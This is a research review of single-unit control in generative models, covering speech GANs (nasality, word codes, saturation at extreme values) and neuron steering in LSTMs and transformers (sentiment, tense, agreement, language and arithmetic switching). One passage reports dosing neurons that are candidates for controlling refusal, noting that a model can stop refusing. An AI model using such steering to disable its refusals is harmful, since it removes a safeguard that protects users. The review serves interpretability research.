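*Exploring How Generative Adversarial Networks Learn Phonological Representations* (Chen and Elsner, 2023) is the main challenge to one-to-one control. It examines nasality, which a sound has when air flows through the nose. English vowels become nasal before consonants such as [n], so the vowel in "ban" is nasal and the one in "bad" is not. The consonant predicts whether the vowel is nasal, so linguists usually assume a single nasal feature that belongs to the consonant. In French, a nasal vowel can occur without a nasal consonant and can distinguish words, such as "ponte" (clutch) from "pote" (buddy). A network with one variable per feature should therefore need one for English nasality and two for French.

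Chen and Elsner trained one ciwGAN on 8,729 English clips and another on 4,686 French clips, each containing a vowel and the consonant after it. They used a neural network rather than hand labelling to detect nasal sounds in 3,840 generated English clips, then ran a regression to find the relevant latent variables. Seven were most strongly associated with nasal consonants, but when the researchers moved each from −5 to 5 in 100 random latent vectors, only z13 and z90 strongly controlled the consonants. Another seven variables correlated with nasal vowels, but moving them produced no regular change in the vowels. The two most promising, z4 and z37, mainly affected the consonants.

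To see how variables work together, Chen and Elsner varied two at once. Each took the 11 integers from −5 to 5, giving a grid of 121 combinations, and the detector measured how often nasal vowels and nasal consonants occurred in each cell. If one variable controls a sound alone, the rate changes along that variable's axis and stays the same along the other. If both matter, the rate may be high only in one corner. They made these grids for the two natural data sets and for two artificially balanced ones, in which every type of syllable was equally common.

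| Training data | When nasal consonants appear | When nasal vowels appear |
|---|---|---|
| English | Depends mainly on z90 | Only together with nasal consonants |
| French | Mainly when z4 is positive, with some influence from z37 | When z88 is positive and z91 is negative |
| Balanced English | Unless z60 and z68 are both negative | When neither z60 nor z71 is negative |
| Balanced French | Without nasal vowels when z60 is negative and z71 is positive | With nasal consonants when z16 is positive and z88 is negative |

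Each row describes a separately trained network, so the same variable number in two rows does not refer to the same variable. The English network came closest to Beguš's account, with one variable largely controlling the one feature that linguists would expect. But the paper is inconsistent about the direction of this effect. In one passage nasality weakens as z90 rises, and in another positive values of z90 produce nasality.

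The French network separated vowels from consonants, as French does, but controlling the vowels required two variables, z88 and z91. Changing only z88 would produce nasal vowels in some clips but not in others, depending on the value of z91.

Balancing the data also changed what the variables controlled. The natural French set had only 47 clips with a nasal vowel before a nasal consonant, compared with 1,031 with a nasal vowel before a stop. When Chen and Elsner made all four types of syllable equally common, and used only the vowel "o" and its nasal counterpart, they no longer found variables that controlled nasal vowels alone. The balanced English network occasionally produced nasal vowels without a nasal consonant, a combination absent from its training labels. Which variables control a sound therefore depends partly on how often it occurs with other sounds, as well as on the rules of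 the language.

### What remains of the one-to-one claim

Chen and Elsner conclude that their results count against Beguš's claim that a GAN has an independent dimension for every phonological feature. They found a single controlling variable in only one of four networks, so someone applying the method to a new language or sound can't assume one exists. The problem is more serious when nobody knows the right answer in advance, as with the sperm whale clicks that Beguš and colleagues studied. If two variables jointly control one property, a search that moves them one at a time could miss the property or mistake it for two.

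Much of Beguš's broader argument still holds. The networks treated nasality differently in English and French, and Chen and Elsner accept this as evidence that GANs can learn phonological distinctions from sound alone. A handful of the 100 variables still had most of the effect. The experiments also did not test the word codes, because the variables in the grids were ordinary random ones, which the Q-network is not trained to recover.

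A corner in a grid can also arise without an interaction, when two variables simply add up, as they do in the regression for [s]. Suppose the log odds of a nasal vowel were z88 − z91 − 7. With z88 at 5 and z91 at −5, the probability would be 95%, and setting either one to 0 would lower it to 12%. Chen and Elsner describe the patterns in the grids but do not test whether a sum would explain them. The difference matters little for control, since both variables have to move in either case.

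The detector adds some uncertainty. TIMIT has no labels for nasal vowels, so for English the researchers trained one classifier on vowels and another on nasal consonants, and counted a sound as a nasal vowel when both responded. This test could miss weakly nasal vowels. With only one network for each data set, it is also unclear how much of the difference between languages would remain after retraining.

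A property that depends on several variables may still be easy to control if it lies along one direction in the latent space. Baas and Kamper (2023), in *Disentanglement in a GAN for Unconditional Speech Synthesis*, designed a newer speech GAN to have such directions. They point out that most of the work by Beguš and by Chen and Elsner relies on older models. Their generator first converts 512 random numbers into another vector of the same length, in which the main ways that speech varies should lie along straight lines. By adding and subtracting whole vectors, rather than scaling a single dimension, they could change the speaker's voice or remove noise from recordings of spoken digits, although they had not trained the model for either task.

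### Separating a sound from its word

Two studies from 2025 look for sounds one step further in, at the fully connected layer, which turns the 100 latent variables into the first set of feature maps. Its output is a sum:

output = b + z₁W₁ + z₂W₂ + … + z₁₀₀W₁₀₀

Here b is a constant, and each W is a grid of weights with 1,024 channels and 16 time positions. Raising one latent variable therefore amplifies everything in its grid, including anything besides the intended property.

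Šegedin and Beguš examined these grids in a ciwGAN trained on nine words. They fed each code variable's grid on its own into the later layers, without the constant or any other variable. Each of the nine grids produced its own word. The grids of the nine random variables with the largest weights produced nothing recognisable, although these variables might still alter a word when added to its code.

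The researchers then cut the grids into columns, one for each position in time. They tried each column and found 12 that each produced an isolated vowel. Columns for similar vowels tended to resemble each other even when they came from different words, though the last vowel of "carry" was an exception. So the network had not stored each word as an indivisible unit, even though its training only required the words to be distinguishable.

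But a column can encode more than a vowel. Šegedin and Beguš took the columns for the vowel in "suit" and the last vowel in "greasy" and placed them side by side in all eight possible sequences of three. Every sequence produced an [s] before the vowel, although neither column did so alone. Both vowels follow an [s] in their original words, and the columns evidently still encode some of it. When they kept only 64 of a column's 1,024 channels and set the rest to zero, some groups of channels produced only a vowel and others only a hiss. The vowel and the hiss are therefore partly separable within a column, but Šegedin and Beguš conclude that columns and speech sounds do not match one to one.

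*A Technique for Isolating Lexically-Independent Phonetic Dependencies in Generative CNNs* (Šegedin, 2025) describes skipping the fully connected layer and feeding random feature maps into the later layers. With the usual 1,024 channels, the output contained almost no speech, so Šegedin trained new models with only eight. Given random maps, these models produced varied sequences of speech-like sounds that did not follow the order of any training word.

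The sequences still reflected a restriction in the training data. One eight-channel model learned from six words, such as "scope" and "past", in which [s] never comes directly before a vowel. Another learned from a set that included "sap" and "six", where it does. In ordinary output, the gap between the end of [s] and the start of the vowel was about 21 milliseconds longer in the model with the restriction. With random maps, the estimated difference was about 13 milliseconds, and the drop from 21 was not statistically significant. The later layers can therefore apply at least part of the restriction without the stored words. Random maps can produce sounds outside their original words, but an experimenter can't use them to choose which sound comes out.

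## Why does an extreme value work, and when does the output collapse?

During training, every latent variable in WaveGAN stays between −1 and 1, yet the generator often produces clear speech when an experimenter sets one of them to 15 or 25. This works mostly because of how the generator's layers treat large numbers. Similar arithmetic applies to transformers, but a large change to one neuron soon reduces their text to repetition or nonsense.

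### How one large number takes over in WaveGAN

In the WaveGAN architecture described by Donahue and colleagues, the first layer multiplies the latent vector z by a matrix W and adds a vector of constants b. Five convolutional layers then turn the result into sound. ReLU follows every layer except the last, which ends in tanh, a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Unlike many networks, WaveGAN does not normalise (rescale) its activations between layers, so a large value stays large until it reaches the tanh.

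If an experimenter sets variable i to a value k, the first layer computes

Wz + b = k·wᵢ + r

Here wᵢ is column i of W, which holds all the weights of that variable, and r is the sum of b and the contributions of the other 99 variables. As k grows, the first term grows with it and r stays the same. Multiplying ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so for positive k

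ReLU(k·wᵢ + r) = k · ReLU(wᵢ + r/k)

As k grows, the term r/k shrinks towards zero and the activations approach k·ReLU(wᵢ), a fixed pattern multiplied by k. The later layers preserve this form because a convolution is linear apart from its added constants, which also become negligible when the input is large enough. Just before the tanh, the value at each audio sample is therefore about k·s + c, where s depends only on wᵢ and the weights of the later layers, and c contains any remaining influence of the other variables and does not grow with k.

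The tanh then limits the result. Suppose s is 0.05 in a quiet part of the clip and 0.2 in a loud part, and c is small enough to ignore.

| k | Quiet part | Loud part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| 25 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

The loud part starts out four times as strong as the quiet part and ends up less than 1.2 times as strong. Samples with a negative s approach −1 in the same way, so the sound wave starts to resemble a square wave that jumps between −1 and 1. But if ReLU has turned off all the activations that feed a stretch of the clip, s is zero there and a larger k changes nothing, so the closure in a [p] or [t] can stay silent while everything around it gets louder.

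The sign of k also matters. A large negative k leaves |k|·ReLU(−wᵢ), which keeps the weights that a positive k would turn off. The two extremes activate different units in the first layer, so the sound at one extreme can't be used to predict the sound at the other.

### How large the value has to be

The column wᵢ dominates only when k·wᵢ outweighs r. A rough calculation shows when this happens. If all the columns had the same length and pointed in unrelated directions, and b were negligible, the other 99 variables would together contribute about as much as one variable set to 5.7. The cosine of the angle between the first layer's sum and the column wᵢ measures how far the column has taken over. It is 0 for perpendicular vectors and 1 for vectors that point the same way. With g = k/5.7, it equals

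g / √(1 + g²)

This gives 0.17 for k = 1, 0.62 for 4.5, 0.93 for 15 and 0.97 for 25. A single variable is therefore a minor influence at the edge of its training range and the main influence at k = 15, and raising k further adds little.

The derivation predicts that clips made with an extreme value will be loud and will differ little from one another, which matches most of what researchers observed. Beguš got near-identical clips from fiwGAN codes at 15. When Beguš set z11 to −25, the hiss was at full volume, and the few clips without an [s] are consistent with a cosine slightly below 1. Beguš and Zhou stopped at 15 in their study of z11 because larger values hardly changed the output.

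The two kinds of saturation could also explain why the loudness of [s] levelled off at about 3.5 while the share of clips with [s] was still rising at 15. Loudness levels off when the tanh nears its limit, and [s] appears in a clip when the column outweighs the other variables. Measuring the values just before the tanh would test this explanation, but Beguš reports only the finished sound.

A column can dominate one part of the clip without dominating the rest, because the first layer's output has 16 time positions and the convolutional filters mix only nearby ones. If z11 has large weights where the [s] belongs and small ones elsewhere, an extreme value of z11 determines the [s], while the other variables determine the vowel. A word code presumably has large weights throughout the word, which would explain why it determines nearly everything.

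### When the fixed sound is not speech

The architecture ensures that the output settles into a fixed pattern, but whether that pattern sounds like speech depends on what training has stored in the column. Šegedin and Beguš tested this almost directly by passing the weights of single variables through the later layers. Only the code variables' weights produced words. An extreme value brings the generator close to the same condition, so it should work for variables that carry a word or sound of their own and fail for others.

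Extreme values failed in the fiwGAN that Beguš trained on every word in the TIMIT corpus. Values far outside the training range made the output unintelligible, so he used codes of 1 or 1.1, although the networks trained on five to ten words had tolerated much higher values. Encoding thousands of words in 13 variables may require fine differences that depend on the constants and the other variables, and a large k would mask these differences. The blend of "like" and "year" at a code value of 15 may be a smaller case of the same problem.

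Other networks reached high success rates at lower code values or kept good sound quality at high ones. In *Modeling speech recognition and synthesis simultaneously* (2022), a code value of 3 produced "greasy" in all 100 clips from a ciwGAN, and "water" in 96 clips from the ciwGAN and 99 from a fiwGAN. *CiwaGAN* (2023) describes a generator that produces mouth movements, which a further stage converts into sound. Its audio quality stayed high even at code values well beyond the training range. Saturation in such a model might exaggerate a mouth position instead of clipping the sound wave, which could be why the quality held up. Beguš and Zhou suspect that the useful range depends on how much training data a network had and how varied the data were. Experimenters therefore have to find the range again for each network.

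### What normalisation changes in a transformer

Unlike WaveGAN, a transformer normalises the residual stream before each block. The simplest version divides the stream by its size, then applies fixed weights to the coordinates. Multiplying the stream by ten therefore leaves the block's input unchanged, so only the stream's direction matters. *Leverage Is Not Reach* (Liu, 2026) uses this fact to work out when changing one neuron can control a language model.

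Let r be the residual stream at one token position, v the neuron's output column and t the dose, meaning the amount that the experimenter adds to the neuron's activation. The stream becomes r + t·v. In most of the cases that Liu measured, v is almost perpendicular to r. The vectors r and t·v then form the short sides of a right triangle, with the new stream as the long side, and the cosine between the new stream and v is

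cos θ = t‖v‖ / √(‖r‖² + t²‖v‖²) = g / √(1 + g²), where g = t‖v‖ / ‖r‖

The bars denote the length of a vector. Liu calls this cosine the control coordinate, though "alignment" is a plainer name. The formula is the same as the rough one for WaveGAN, except that the existing stream replaces the other 99 latent variables.

A very high dose is worse for a language model than for WaveGAN, which generates the whole clip in a single pass and can still produce a word from one fixed pattern. In a language model, the residual stream then points along v at every token position, regardless of the text, so later layers receive nearly the same input each time. The model needs a different input at each step to choose a different token, so its output becomes repetitive.

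### The budget, the trigger and the ceiling

Liu measures the dose t relative to a "coherence budget", B = ‖r‖/‖v‖, so that g = t/B. At a dose of B, the added vector is as long as the stream and the alignment is 0.71. The behaviour appears at an alignment called the trigger, and the output stops being coherent at an alignment called the collapse ceiling. According to Liu's "control-window law", coherent control exists only when the trigger is lower than the ceiling.

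For example, a stream of length 100 and an output column of length 2 give B = 50. If the behaviour's trigger is an alignment of 0.3, then g = 0.3/√(1 − 0.3²), or about 0.314, and the behaviour appears at a dose of gB, or about 15.7. If the output collapses at 1.5B, which is an alignment of 0.83, the experimenter can use any dose from 15.7 to 75. But if it collapses at 0.31B, as Liu reports for Google's Gemma-3, the text fails at a dose of 15.5, before the behaviour appears, so there is no usable dose. A behaviour with a trigger of 0.25 would appear at 12.9, so only doses from 12.9 to 15.5 would work.

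Liu raised the dose on 24 random neurons in each of six models until the text broke down. Liu measured breakdown by the share of adjacent word pairs that are distinct, which falls when the text repeats. In the five Qwen and Llama models, collapse came at 1.37 to 1.65 times the budget on average. Two more models, Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, gave 1.79 and 1.38. The budget explained between 25% and 97% of the variation in collapse dose within a model, so it predicts collapse much better in some models than in others.

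Gemma's low figure probably has to do with the fact that nearly all of its stream's length lies in one dimension. Suppose one coordinate accounts for 95% of the squared length of a stream of length 100. The other coordinates together have a length of only about 22, so an added vector of length 31 outweighs them, though it is short compared with the whole stream. This explanation works only for the extreme case. Phi-3.5-mini's stream is also concentrated, though less than Gemma's, and the model tolerates about as high a dose as the Qwen models. Across all eight models, the correlation between concentration and collapse was not statistically significant.

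A second obstacle in Gemma is that it normalises the output of each feed-forward block before adding it to the stream, which limits what any neuron in the block can contribute. Liu clamped four Gemma neurons to values as extreme as 80 and −80, and none reached an alignment above 0.19. Adding v directly to the stream avoids this limit, but the text then collapses at about 0.3. In the Llama and Qwen models, which lack this normalisation step, clamping a neuron had the same effect as adding its vector to the stream.

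### Switching the language and the arithmetic

One of Liu's two clearest examples is a neuron in Qwen3-4B that makes the model answer English questions in Chinese. When asked "What is a computer?", the model gave a fluent definition in Chinese. It switched to Chinese on all 12 test prompts, and did so even when instructed to answer only in English. The trigger was 0.32 and the ceiling was 0.84.

The other neuron, in Llama-3.1-8B, turns addition into multiplication, so that the prompt "3 + 4 =" leads to "3 × 4 = 12". The switch began at an alignment of about 0.3, and the output started to deteriorate at about 0.75. Between those values the model calculated the products correctly, so the dose had changed the task without destroying the model's arithmetic ability. Both neurons worked only with a negative dose, and the alignments here omit the minus sign. For each neuron, ten random neurons from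 the same layer, with similar budgets, never produced the switch.

Near the ceiling, a program that only looks for Chinese characters would count collapsed output as a successful switch, because the Qwen model still wrote Chinese after its text had become repetitive. The measure based on word pairs also fails because Chinese has no spaces between words, so Liu counted distinct characters instead. Collapsed text can also look like a random scramble. At high doses, some Qwen outputs remained fluent but drifted away from the task, which neither count would detect.

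Some behaviours seem to have no such neuron. Liu looked for one that would make Llama answer in JSON, a structured data format, and screened 57,344 neurons by how strongly they favoured an opening bracket. Some made the model begin with a bracket, but even with the best candidate, the model produced valid JSON on only one prompt in four.

### How well the law predicts

Before dosing fifteen further neurons in five models, Liu recorded predictions of each neuron's ceiling and whether it had a usable window. The neurons were candidates for controlling refusal, and for most of them Liu assumed a trigger of 0.45 based on the type of behaviour. Liu also found that a model can stop refusing without giving a substantive answer.

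The predicted ceilings were off by 0.14 on average, or about 0.07 for neurons in the first 80% of a model's layers. A much cruder guess of 0.83 for every Qwen and Llama neuron and 0.30 for both Gemma neurons also gives an average error of 0.14 on Liu's figures. These two ceilings correspond to collapse at 1.5 and 0.31 times the budget B. When the ceiling is expressed as an alignment, the budget cancels out and leaves only the multiple of B at which the text collapses, which varies little outside Gemma. The budget may still help in choosing a dose, because the length of the stream varies about tenfold between layers, but the error in alignment does not measure that benefit.

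Eleven of the fifteen verdicts were correct. Always guessing "open" would have scored ten, since ten of the neurons had a window. The difference is one neuron, and a method that is right two-thirds of the time would get at least eleven out of fifteen in about 40% of such tests. The advantage also comes entirely from Gemma, where Liu correctly predicted that neither neuron would have a window. On the other thirteen neurons, Liu was right nine times, while always guessing "open" would have been right ten times. Liu acknowledges that the verdicts barely beat the baseline and treats the error on the ceiling as the main result.

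The four wrong verdicts had different causes. According to Liu, two neurons were so late in the network that too few layers remained to turn the change into a behaviour. A third neuron's effect was too weak to count. Liu had expected the fourth to be useless because an earlier test at a fixed dose produced only broken text, but gradually increasing the dose revealed a range that changed the behaviour without breaking the text.

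### Is the law a tautology?

Coherent control means that the behaviour appears while the output is still coherent. Liu concedes that saying this happens between the trigger and the ceiling nearly repeats the definition, but replies that the law can be tested because it fixes both thresholds in advance, so each new neuron could prove the prediction wrong. The ceiling is predicted from the model's weights and one run on ordinary text, and the trigger from the type of behaviour, the layer and the length of the output.

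This reply is only partly convincing. The collapse multiple for a new family of models still has to be measured by pushing neurons until the output collapses, since the concentration of the stream predicts it poorly. The trigger is even less predictable. In the test of fifteen neurons, the measured triggers ranged from 0.22 to 0.70, while the usual guess is 0.45. Liu also tried to predict triggers from a model's response to doses too small to change its behaviour. The average response was 0.16 for neurons that gave control and 0.13 for random neurons in the same layers, and one random neuron scored higher than three of the four that gave control.

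In six models, the measured alignments matched the curve g/√(1 + g²) to two decimal places. The alignment must follow this curve whenever one vector is added at right angles to another, so the match confirms that v and r are nearly perpendicular but does not show how the models behave.

Liu specified in advance two results that would each refute the law: a neuron whose trigger lies below its predicted ceiling but which gives no coherent control, or a collapse far below the predicted ceiling. By Liu's count, none of the fifteen neurons met either condition. Yet one of the two late-layer neurons had a predicted ceiling of 0.74 and a measured one of 0.27, so the text collapsed at about a quarter of the expected dose. Liu classifies this neuron as having no reachable trigger, and does not define how far below the prediction a collapse must be to count against the law.

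In another case, the first measurement put the trigger above the ceiling even though the neuron gave control. Liu traced this to a collapse recorded with the wrong sign of dose, and measuring again with the right sign removed the contradiction. A neuron that works only with a negative dose should have its ceiling measured with a negative dose too, so the correction is reasonable, but it was made after the result was known.

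### The trigger depends on the length of the output

Each token a language model generates becomes part of its input, so a small push can build up over many tokens. Liu measured how long the language neuron took to switch Qwen to Chinese. At an alignment of 0.28 or more, the first token was already Chinese. At 0.20 the switch took 96 tokens, and below about 0.18 no switch occurred. The estimated trigger dose therefore depends on how many tokens an experimenter checks. In the example with a budget of 50, it would be about 14.6 based on the first token alone and 10.2 after 96 tokens.

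The arithmetic neuron behaved differently. None of the 13 doses Liu tried produced a multiplication within the first six tokens. The switch to multiplication appeared at the eighth token, and a higher dose did not make it appear earlier. Part of this delay may reflect the answer's format, since the model writes out the sum before giving the result. Liu notes in an appendix that the result appears at about the eighth token anyway, so a test at the first token is too early to detect it.

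To test whether the effect would last, Liu stopped steering the neuron partway through the output. The model returned to addition in most cases, but it continued in Chinese in 83% to 100% of cases. The Chinese text already in the output was enough to explain why it stayed in Chinese. When Liu supplied a Chinese opening without changing the neuron, the model continued in Chinese on 11 of 12 prompts, compared with none after an ordinary opening.

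The ceiling probably also depends on the output's length, although it is a constant in the law. Liu mentions that applying the dose throughout a long output makes the output collapse, but did not measure how the ceiling changes with how long the dose lasts. A window found on short answers may therefore be too wide for long ones.

### Why gradient rankings missed the neurons that gave control

Testing every neuron in a large model would take too long, so researchers often use gradients to choose candidates. A gradient estimates how much a very small change in an activation would affect the output. In Liu's tests, gradients were a poor way to find neurons that control behaviour. The language neuron ranked in the bottom few percent by gradient, and the arithmetic neuron came last in a group of 61. In Qwen2.5-3B, the top 20 neurons by gradient included none of four that Liu already knew to control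 a behaviour, and 15 of the 20 had no effect.

Liu gives two reasons. The gradient score grows with the length of v, and a neuron with a long output column has a small budget. Within a layer, the ranking therefore favours neurons that reach collapse at a low dose. The second reason is that a controlling neuron may push the stream in a direction that has almost no immediate effect on the choice between two behaviours. Later layers then amplify the change, but only if it is large enough. Suppose that a behaviour appears when a score M rises above zero, and that M depends on the alignment x as follows:

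M = −1 + 10x²

At x = 0 the gradient is zero, so the neuron looks irrelevant. The score has risen only to −0.9 at x = 0.1, but it passes zero at about x = 0.32. Liu tried to derive a formula for the trigger from this kind of curve and failed. Some neurons in Qwen models had much stronger curvature than the arithmetic neuron and still controlled nothing. The curve can explain why the gradient doesn't reveal a known neuron, but it doesn't help find new ones.

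Liu instead runs the model on contrasting prompts, ranks neurons by how much their activity differs, and tests the candidates at a range of doses. In the comparison on Qwen2.5-3B, the 19 neurons selected this way included all four known ones. This is weaker evidence for the method than it appears, because Liu seems to have originally found those four with the same kind of contrast. The comparison also covers only one model and the simplest type of gradient, calculated for the next token. Liu makes no claim about methods that add up gradients over a range of doses or a longer output, which might detect effects that appear only at a higher dose or after several tokens.

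## What have single units controlled in text models?

Between 2017 and 2019, researchers tried to steer recurrent networks by changing one to five units at a time. Transformers then replaced recurrent networks in most language work. Since 2025, studies of transformers have mostly changed groups of neurons, often hundreds at once, although Liu's language and arithmetic neurons each worked when changed alone.

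### How a recurrent unit keeps a value

The early studies all used a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which reads text one piece at a time. Each of its units carries a stored value, called the cell, from one step to the next:

cell = f · (previous cell) + i · (candidate)

output = o · tanh(cell)

At every step, the network computes the three gates f, i and o, which lie between 0 and 1, and a candidate value between −1 and 1. When f is close to 1 and i is close to 0, the unit keeps its old value and ignores the new input. At f = 0.98, 90% of a stored value remains after five steps, while at f = 0.8 only a third does. One unit can therefore carry information across many words. Its output lies between −1 and 1.

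### A sentiment unit in product reviews

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a variant of the LSTM with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon reviews, only to predict the next byte, which in English text is usually one character. They then fitted classifiers that used the units' values to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, and found that the classifiers relied mostly on one unit. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30% of film reviews from IMDB correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units.

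Radford and colleagues clamped the unit at every step to 1 or −1, the two ends of its range. The model then wrote mostly favourable reviews at 1 and mostly unfavourable ones at −1, but the paper gives no success rate. It prints five samples for each setting, and three of the five negative ones open with praise, such as "Great little item". Radford and colleagues suggest that the training data may be responsible, because it contained more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. This imbalance also makes the positive samples weak evidence of control, since the model would probably have written mostly favourable reviews without clamping.

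The experiment also leaves open whether the model needs this unit. The small gap between 92.30% and 92.88% shows that the other units add little to what this one encodes, but they may encode the same information. One way to test this would have been to remove the unit and check whether the model could still keep a consistent tone.

Radford and colleagues don't know why sentiment ended up in one unit, but they suggest two possible reasons. A review's tone helps predict much of its wording, so tracking tone greatly improves the model's predictions. An LSTM's gates also act on each coordinate separately, which may lead the network to represent a property in its own coordinate.

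### Tense, number and gender in translation

Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, attempted finer control and measured how often it worked. (Anthony Bau led this study, and David Bau led *GAN Dissection*.) Their models translated United Nations documents from English. In each model, one LSTM with two layers of 500 units encoded the English sentence, and a second LSTM generated the translation.

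The researchers looked for neurons in the reading network whose values predicted a property of the translated word, such as past or present tense. They averaged each neuron's value over past-tense words and over present-tense words, then used the two averages to choose a new value, sometimes well outside the range between them. They set the neuron to this value only at the relevant English word and let the second network translate. They counted a change as a success if the matching word in the translation had the desired property.

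In the English–Spanish model, adjusting a single neuron changed past tense to present in 67% of cases and present to past in 49%. The best success rate for changing number (singular or plural) was 37%, with five neurons. For gender it was 21%, also with five, and adding more neurons did not help. At the best success rate for tense, the translations lost about 2 points of BLEU, a 0-to-100 score of how closely a translation matches a human one.

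Changing the tense neuron removed the old tense more reliably than it produced the new one. Of 1,225 past-tense verbs, 85 (7%) stayed in the past and 311 (25%) ended up without any recognisable tense. Of 3,235 present-tense verbs, 256 (8%) stayed in the present and 1,363 (42%) ended up without a tense. Bau and colleagues count the loss of tense as a partial success. Some of these verbs may have lacked a tense in the ordinary translation too, since a translator can turn a verb into a noun, but the paper doesn't report how many did.

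They suspect that number and gender are harder to control than tense because more neurons encode them. Spanish grammar may also contribute. A Spanish verb has both past and present forms, but most nouns have a fixed gender, so changing the gender usually requires a different noun. In one example, the model had to replace "partes" with "partidos" to make "parties" masculine.

The activation value needed varied widely. When the model translated "The interested parties", a value of 0.125 gave the correct singular "La parte interesada", while 0.5 gave "Gran útil", roughly "great useful", which is singular but meaningless. To change a sentence from past to present, Bau and colleagues used −1 in Russian, −20 in French and −50 in Chinese, although an LSTM unit never goes below −1 by itself. Chinese verbs don't mark tense, and the change there was from "supports" to "is supporting". The researchers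 picked these examples by hand, so they show that the method can work but not how often.

### Two units that remember the subject's number

*The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, by Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), examines which units a model needs for subject-verb agreement, rather than which ones can steer it. Their LSTM, trained on Wikipedia, had two layers of 650 units. In a sentence like "the boy near the cars greets the guy", the verb has to agree with "boy" even though "cars" is closer. The researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to "greets" and "greet", so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They then set each of the 1,300 units to zero, one at a time.

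Only two units, when removed, consistently reduced accuracy on the hard sentences to around chance. Removing unit 988 cut it from 87.2% to 54.2% when a singular subject was followed by a plural noun. Removing unit 776 cut it from 92.0% to 48.0% when a plural subject was followed by a singular noun. Each unit mattered for only one kind of subject, whereas the sentiment unit handled both good and bad reviews.

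The gates control when these units store and use information. At a singular subject, unit 988's input gate opens and the unit stores a negative value. The input gate then mostly closes and the forget gate f stays high, so "cars" can't overwrite that value. Just before the verb, the output gate opens. The unit's output weights to singular verb forms are also negative, so multiplying them by the stored value gives a positive number, which raises the score of "greets".

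In short sentences such as "the boy greets the guy", removing either unit made little difference. Other units also carry the number of the most recent noun, which is enough to choose the right verb form when no other noun comes between subject and verb. A test that used only such sentences would have missed both units. Lakretz and colleagues repeated their main findings in models trained from different random starts, a check missing from most of the GAN studies. But they did not set a unit to a chosen value to force a singular or plural verb, so their results don't show that either unit can control the model's writing.

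### How researchers find language-specific neurons

Work on transformers has concentrated on a larger property, the language of the text. Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, studied 18 languages in six models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. They chose neurons with an existing method that compares how often each neuron is active in different languages.

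The method runs the model on text in every language and records the share of tokens on which a neuron's activation is above zero. Dividing these shares by their sum gives numbers p₁, p₂, … that add up to 1, and the neuron's score is their entropy:

entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

A neuron that is active on 60% of Thai tokens and 2% of tokens in each of two other languages has an entropy of about 0.28. Equal activity in all three would give the maximum entropy, 1.10. Rahmanisa and colleagues discarded neurons that were rarely active in every language and kept those in the lowest 1% by entropy. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model has about 530,000 feed-forward neurons, so they kept at most about 5,300, or roughly 300 per language if split evenly.

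The selection relies on correlation alone. A neuron could be active mainly in Thai text because it responds to Thai place names, and amplifying it would bring out a topic as well as a language. Andrylie and colleagues tried to avoid this problem with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a layer's output as a combination of many directions, only a few of which are active at a time. In a small Llama model, they found 540 directions, each specific to one of 15 languages. Activating many of them together could shift the model's writing into the chosen language.

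### Does amplification change the output language?

Rahmanisa and colleagues report that their best settings steer the model to the target language more than 90% of the time. These settings clamped each selected neuron to its highest or median average activation in sentences of the target language. The 90% figure does not measure how often the model changed language, however.

Their score compares the probabilities of two versions of the same answer, such as the name of a country in Indonesian and in Chinese. An intervention succeeds if it raises the probability of the Chinese version relative to the Indonesian one by any amount. If the Chinese answer went from a probability of 0.001 to 0.002 and the Indonesian one stayed at 0.9, the intervention would count as a full success, although the model would still answer in Indonesian. The opposite intervention can also count as a success. In the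 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, setting the English neurons to zero shifted Indonesian answers towards English in 100% of cases, as did amplifying them.

A translation test from the same paper comes closer to measuring a change of language. The researchers asked the models to translate English sentences "into the target language" without naming it. Unsteered models scored close to zero on BLEU, presumably because nothing in the prompt indicated which language to use. Amplifying the intended language's neurons could supply that information.

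| Model and language | BLEU, language named | BLEU, language not named | Not named, neurons amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, Indonesian | 21.3 | 1.1 | 25.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Portuguese | 36.5 | 1.3 | 25.3 |
| SeaLLMs-v3 7B, French | 30.5 | 0.3 | 25.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, French | 26.5 | 0.8 | 9.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B, Russian | 13.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

In the first three rows, the amplified neurons strongly influenced which language the model translated into. To reach these scores, the model must have written most of its translations in the right language. In Gemma, the effect was much weaker for French and absent for Russian, even though the smaller Gemma model had scored 100% for both languages on the answer-probability measure. A low BLEU score can result from a translation in the wrong language or a bad one in the right language, so these scores don't show which problem occurred.

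In the smallest Qwen model, amplifying a language's own neurons generally improved translation into that language more than amplifying another language's neurons did. Related languages were an exception. For example, Malay neurons also improved translation into Indonesian. When the prompt did name the language, amplification made little difference or slightly lowered the score in most cases, probably because the prompt was already enough to set the output language.

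Rahmanisa and colleagues amplified hundreds of neurons, chosen by activity, and did not test how many they could leave out. Liu's work on a language neuron showed that a switch does not require hundreds.

### Effects on accuracy

Rahmanisa and colleagues measured how amplifying a language's neurons affects a model's accuracy on questions in that language and in others. On three benchmarks of knowledge and common-sense reasoning, amplifying a language's own neurons changed accuracy by between −0.8 and +1.3 percentage points on average, depending on the model, though individual languages gained as much as 10 points. Amplifying another language's neurons was more harmful, with accuracy on XWinograd, a test of what a pronoun refers to, falling by 3.4 to 7.2 points on average.

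*Cross-Lingual Activation Steering for Multilingual Language Models* (Pokharel, Agrawal and Nagar, 2026) argues that multiplying a neuron's activation might do less damage than clamping it, because multiplication keeps the neuron's response to the input. The paper proposes a multiplicative method for improving accuracy in languages other than English. In six of the later layers of a Llama and a Qwen model, the method multiplies the activations of neurons active in only one language by 1 + α, and those of neurons active in several languages by 1 − λ. Here λ is the number of language-specific neurons divided by the number of shared ones. With 200 specific and 10,000 shared neurons, λ would be 0.02, so the shared neurons' activations would shrink by 2%.

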